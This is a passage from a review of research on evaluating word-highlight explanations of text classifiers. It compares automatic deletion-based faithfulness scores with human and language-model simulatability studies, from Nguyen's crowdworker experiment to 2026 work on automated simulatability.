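Nguyen describes two explanations that led workers to the wrong answer. One was for an e-mail from the atheism newsgroup that the network had confidently labelled Christianity. The highlighted words were "thank", "mail", "discussions", "seminary", "before", "thanks", "question", "fill", "affected", "during" and "proofs", all of which were more common in the Christianity group. The explanation did well on the automatic test because its switching point was low, meaning that deleting a small share of the words changed the label.

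Workers guessed atheism. The text made clear which group the e-mail came from, and apart from "seminary" the highlights gave a lay reader little reason to think of Christianity. A reader who didn't know how often "thanks" appeared in each group would not expect it to be evidence of religion. The highlights also left out words that counted against the prediction, including "atheism" and "atheists".

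The other explanation was for a negative film review that the network had labelled positive. Omission picked out "believes", "become", "hair", "unhappy", "quentin", "directed", "runs", "filled", "fiction" and "clint". The network had learned from its training data to associate names such as "quentin" and "clint" with positive reviews. Most workers guessed negative, which is understandable because "unhappy" is the only word with an obvious sentiment. Nguyen gives no deletion score for this review, so the e-mail is the clearer case of disagreement between the tests.

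### A poor proxy, or a different quality

These cases may mean that the deletion score is a poor proxy for usefulness. Explanations are meant for people, and someone who chose them by switching point would have approved one that misled its readers. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that performance on any proxy should reflect performance in real settings.

The other reading is that the two tests measure different things. Deletion measures whether the network's output depended on the highlighted words, while the crowd test measures whether people can work out the output from them. Both results for the e-mail can then be right. The network depended on those words, but workers could not tell which class the words indicated because they had never seen the training data.

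Jacovi and Goldberg give the main argument for keeping the two separate. They extend their warning about human ratings to measures of how well people perform with an explanation. In their example, a system highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although they learn nothing about how the system works. Forward prediction has a similar problem. A program could highlight a word like "brilliant" whenever the network's output was positive, and workers would guess the output correctly whether or not the network had used that word.

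Yet the same paper counts Nguyen's experiment as a test of faithfulness. By that standard, the e-mail's highlights would be unfaithful because workers guessed atheism, even though the network's label depended on the highlighted words. But the text and the workers' own associations with its words also shaped their guesses. Workers were also guessing the output for the same text that the highlights explained, a design that Hase and Bansal later criticised.

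Researchers still describe the test as a measure of either faithfulness or usefulness. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) cites Nguyen's experiment as an example of measuring the faithfulness of explanations by having people simulate the model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) calls simulatability a special case of faithfulness, but uses it to measure usefulness.

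In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness is not enough, because a highlight can carry information in a way its reader doesn't expect. They studied models that first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. For one such model on film reviews, the number of selected words and the counts of punctuation and capital letters in them were enough to predict the model's label 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the same counts from the full text. The selection may therefore have encoded the label partly in commas and capitals, where readers wouldn't think to look for it. The e-mail can be described in a similar way, since readers are almost as unlikely to see "thanks" as a sign of Christianity.

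People can also misread accurate highlights. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that a word's length affected how important crowdworkers thought it was, even when the display showed its importance explicitly. Some of the disagreement in Nguyen's data could come from how the highlights were displayed rather than which words were highlighted.

Nguyen's proposed fixes support the view that the tests measure different things. She suggests showing how often each highlighted word occurs in each class, or adding the training documents that most influenced the prediction. Either could have helped workers see that the classifier treated "quentin" as praise. These additions wouldn't change the ranking of the words, so the switching point and AOPC would stay the same while people's guesses improved.

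The experiment covered only one small network and two tasks with two labels each, so it is uncertain how often the two tests would disagree elsewhere. In both tasks, single words often indicate the label, which suits both word highlights and deletion tests. Nguyen expects that both may be insufficient for tasks where single words are not predictive.

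## Later comparisons with people, and with language models in their place

Two years after Nguyen's paper, Hase and Bansal objected to two features of its design. Workers guessed the model's output for the same text that the highlights explained, so the highlights could give the answer away. No workers saw the texts without highlights either, so the experiment could not measure how much the highlights helped beyond reading the text alone.

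The first objection is hard to answer because a worker who sees only praise in bold can infer that the output was positive without learning how the network would classify another review. Nguyen's task therefore measures how well highlights communicate one output, not how well workers understand the classifier.

The random highlights partly answer the second objection. Workers shown random highlights saw the same texts with the same number of bold words, so the advantage of the real methods must come from which words were bold. Workers might have done better with plain text than with random highlights, but Nguyen's sampling of classifier mistakes limits how much better. A reader who shared none of those mistakes could have matched the network on at most 62% of the film reviews, well below the 87% for word omission. On the newsgroup messages, the limit was 69% and the best method reached 79%,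 so the case is weaker there. The lack of a plain-text condition doesn't affect the correlations between deletion scores and guesses, because workers saw highlights for every guess used in them.

### Testing people on new texts

Hase and Bansal designed an experiment to avoid both problems. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected over 2,100 responses in person. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were wrong on half of the items.

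In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then guessed its outputs for new items. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and guessed again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an item and its output and guessed the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one.

With the two tests combined, LIME raised accuracy on text by 0.99 percentage points from a baseline of about 63% (p = 0.834), and on tabular data by 11.25 points from a baseline of about 71% (p = 0.014). None of the other four methods, including one that showed several explanations together, produced a significant gain on either kind of data. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but seeing the same items a second time could also have helped, which makes the result on text look even weaker.

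The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for LIME on text runs from about −9 to +11 points, which allows for a useful gain but excludes one close to the 30 points by which LIME beat random highlights on Nguyen's film reviews. The texts, people and baselines differed, but the most likely reason for most of the gap is that Nguyen's workers could see highlights for the very text they were judging. Memory may also have contributed, since students could not look back at the examples during the forward test and some found them hard to remember.

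An explanation of one text can reveal little about a similar one, as one counterfactual item shows. The model had rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, but its output became negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME had given all three original words weights below 0.04, so its explanation gave no reason to expect a change. Across all the methods, students who had seen an explanation made only 7 correct guesses out of 13 on this item.

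The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. These ratings did not predict whether the students guessed correctly. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, chose a task where reading the text helps little. Their models detected fake hotel reviews with almost 90% accuracy, while people manage about 60%. The 173 participants first guessed a model's output for a review, then tried to reword the review to lower the model's confidence. During training they saw highlights and could see how each edit changed the model's output. After every two training reviews, they did a test review without highlights.

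The table shows the results. The edits are from the test reviews, and the guesses are from both phases because participants always guessed before seeing any highlights.

| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence after edits, in points | Outputs changed by edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression, its own word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
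| BERT, none | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT, word weights of a linear imitator | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, the same plus word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved the guesses. Even the weights of a logistic regression model, which are perfectly faithful to it, did not help people predict its output on other reviews.

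The methods did differ in how much they helped participants with editing. For BERT, the most helpful explanations came from a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate it. Participants saw the 20 words that the linear model associated most strongly with each class, along with highlights based on its weights. This is similar to Nguyen's suggestion of showing how often each highlighted word occurs in each class.

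Arora and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown that any automatic metric correlates with a human measure of explanation quality. Nguyen had reported such correlations three years before, in a paper that their review of earlier work doesn't discuss. Taken generally, their claim is therefore wrong, unless guessing the classifier's output doesn't count as a measure of quality. A narrower claim would be fair, since Nguyen had not shown that deletion scores predict how well people anticipate a model's behaviour on new texts. Arora and colleagues did not test this either, because they computed no automatic scores for their explanations.

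### Direct comparisons of automatic and human scores

Three later studies compared automatic scores with human ones, and all three report little agreement. None used Nguyen's combination of deletion scores and people's guesses about a model's output, so they are only indirect evidence about her result.

Of the later comparisons, *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021) is the closest to Nguyen's in method. Biessmann and Refiano took photographs of happy and angry faces and showed only the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest, between 5% and 60% of the image. The image classifier and 62 crowdworkers then had to name the emotion. People did best with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, and worst with the plain gradient. The classifier's accuracy gave no clear ranking of the methods, and at some settings it was highest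 with the plain gradient.

But the workers were recognising emotions, not predicting the classifier's output. A method that left the outline of a smile visible would score well with them whether or not the classifier used the smile. The disagreement shows that the pixels that help a person are not always the ones that help the network, but not that the automatic score failed to measure faithfulness.

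A different Nguyen, Giang Nguyen, led the second study. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people images with a classifier's predicted label and confidence, and asked them whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap of the important pixels. The automatic scores measured how well the heatmap matched a box that a person had drawn around the object. These scores correlated with people's accuracy at 0.15 to 0.22 for one heatmap method, GradCAM, on a general collection of images. In the other cases, which included photographs of dog breeds, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

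Giang Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the scores correlate poorly with human performance. Dong Nguyen's paper calls its correlations moderate, yet those for film reviews that the network classified correctly were only between 0.14 and 0.20 in size. The two papers therefore differ more in how they describe their correlations than in the correlations themselves. The 2021 comparison also covered only correct predictions, whereas AOPC had matched Dong Nguyen's crowd best on the network's mistakes. Some heatmaps had only two viewers, so chance will have weakened the correlations further. Comparing a heatmap with a bounding box also tests its plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the classifier, which may rely on the background.

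They also showed participants the three most similar training images from the predicted class. On the general images, participants who saw these were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for GradCAM and 72.4% for confidence alone. On the dog images, such examples lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. These results give some support to Dong Nguyen's suggestion of adding training documents to highlights, though apparently not where the examples are hard for a layperson to tell apart.

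*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the three, compares seven automatic scores with people's average ratings of counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have changed the output, such as a different smell that would have made a classifier call a mushroom edible. In the study, 167 participants rated 85 of these explanations for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail.

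Across all 85 explanations, only one of the seven scores correlated significantly with the average rating, at 0.307. That score measures how much closer the changed input lies to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value. Within individual datasets, several scores correlated negatively with ratings of explanations about mushrooms, several correlated positively for obesity levels, and none correlated significantly for heart disease.

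These results are weaker evidence against automatic scores than they seem. Each dataset supplied only 25 or 30 explanations, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.50 or more, and Dong Nguyen found none that large. A true correlation of 0.30 would reach significance in such a sample only about a third of the time. The pooled sample of 85 would usually detect 0.30, but would often miss the correlations of 0.15 to 0.20 that are common in Nguyen's results. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a score correlating with human judgement at less than 0.30 has little practical value. Most of Nguyen's correlations for single explanations also fall below that threshold.

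Their human measure is also a rating, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict how much an explanation helps. An automatic score could therefore reflect how much explanations help people even if it doesn't match which ones they like.

### A case where the rankings agreed

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, report much better agreement. They studied short text descriptions of what activates a single neuron in an image classifier. A good description should fit the images that activate the neuron and no others, so they scored each description by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described thing. SigLIP, a vision-language model, judged whether each image fitted the description in the automatic version, and crowdworkers judged this in the human version.

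The table compares five methods of writing descriptions on two networks. The human scores cover 100 neurons per network.

| Method | ResNet-50, automatic | ResNet-50, human | ViT, automatic | ViT, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
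| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

The order is the same for ViT. For ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect moves from fourth to second, though its lead over CLIP-Dissect is well within the margin of error. Oikarinen and colleagues also report human scores that use SigLIP to correct for careless workers, but those are less suitable for this comparison because SigLIP then influences both sets of scores.

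SigLIP's scores probably agreed with the crowdworkers' because both were calculated with the same formula from answers to the same question about the same kind of image. The automatic version only had to be good at recognising things in pictures. In Nguyen's study, the deletion scores and the crowdworkers' task measured different things, so agreement was harder to reach.

### Words that people mark as reasons

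Dong Nguyen has since worked on another human standard for judging explanations: human rationales, the words that people mark as their reasons for giving a text a label. Researchers often treat these rationales as the correct answer and score a model's highlights by how well they match. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) surveys how researchers collect and use them.

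The survey gives several reasons for caution. People often disagree about which words to mark, although they agree more than chance would predict. One study found systematic differences between demographic groups, which suggests there may be no single human way of reasoning to compare a model with. Few studies ask people to mark every relevant word, so a relevant word that a model highlights can count as an error because the annotator had already marked enough to justify the label.

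Even complete marks would show only how a person decided. Like the markings that Mohseni and Ragan collected, they cannot show whether a mismatch comes from the explanation or the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a mismatch can still reveal that a model relies on accidental patterns. Before drawing that conclusion, a developer needs some other reason to believe that the highlights are faithful.

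Human rationales can also be used to train models. In *BERT, are you paying attention?* (2026), Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues trained language models to focus their attention weights on the words people had marked. This often improved accuracy, especially with little training data. But focusing attention on randomly chosen words often helped about as much, perhaps because the extra noise kept the models from memorising their training texts. Like the random highlights of 2018, the random words provided a baseline. Without it, the improvement would have seemed to prove that the models had learned from human reasons.

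Attention on the marked words did help more than attention on random words when the training data contained a strong false clue. The researchers changed the punctuation in 75% of 500 film reviews so that positive ones used exclamation marks and negative ones used question marks. They then tested BERT on unaltered reviews, using the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. BERT scored 0.55 after ordinary training, 0.57 with attention on random words and 0.83 with attention on the marked words. All three versions scored almost zero when the test reviews had the opposite punctuation, so training with the marked words had reduced the model's reliance on the clue but had not removed it.

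The team also explained the models' outputs with SHAP, a word attribution method based on Shapley values. SHAP's explanations did not reflect the change, even where the models clearly behaved differently on the altered reviews. Either the training altered the models' decisions only slightly or SHAP failed to detect the difference. Comparing SHAP's highlights with human marks could not have shown which of these was true.

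### Language models as the guessers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now give the guessing task to a language model. In this method, called automated simulatability, the model reads examples of a classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, tests whether these predictions depend on the explanations at all.

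For the most part they did not. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a guesser that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Language models that saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which required them to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably the texts that misled the classifier often misled the language models too.

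Adding explanations produced only small gains with three of the four guessing models, and the pattern reversed with the fourth. This held for word attributions from LIME, written reasons and lists of concepts the classifier had learned. On one set of film reviews, the guesses matched the correct label almost 100% of the time regardless of the explanation. Explanations helped most where the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Telling the guessing models to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

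One possible remedy is to hide the class names, so that the guesser has to choose between labels like "Class 1" and "Class 2". The researchers tested this with a deliberately empty explanation that only named the predicted class. For a biography labelled "Class 1", for example, the explanation would be "surgeon". This beat every real concept-based method because the guesser could use it to work out which hidden label was which, even though it contained no information about how the classifier decided.

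Nguyen's workers could also bypass the explanations. On the newsgroup messages they seem to have partly labelled the texts themselves, whereas they made little use of the long film reviews and gained much more from good highlights. A language model processes the whole text every time and can already judge a film review, so highlights help it less than they help a hurried person. Highlights that help a language model only slightly could therefore still help people a lot.

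The recommended safeguards include testing on extra texts that the classifier got wrong, as Nguyen did, and always including an explanation that reveals the label and nothing else. The guessing models in these tests had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. Today's strongest models might make better use of explanations, but they are also better at labelling texts without them.

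Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found larger benefits when 18 language models explained their own answers. With these explanations, other models achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in predicting answers to slightly different questions. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.
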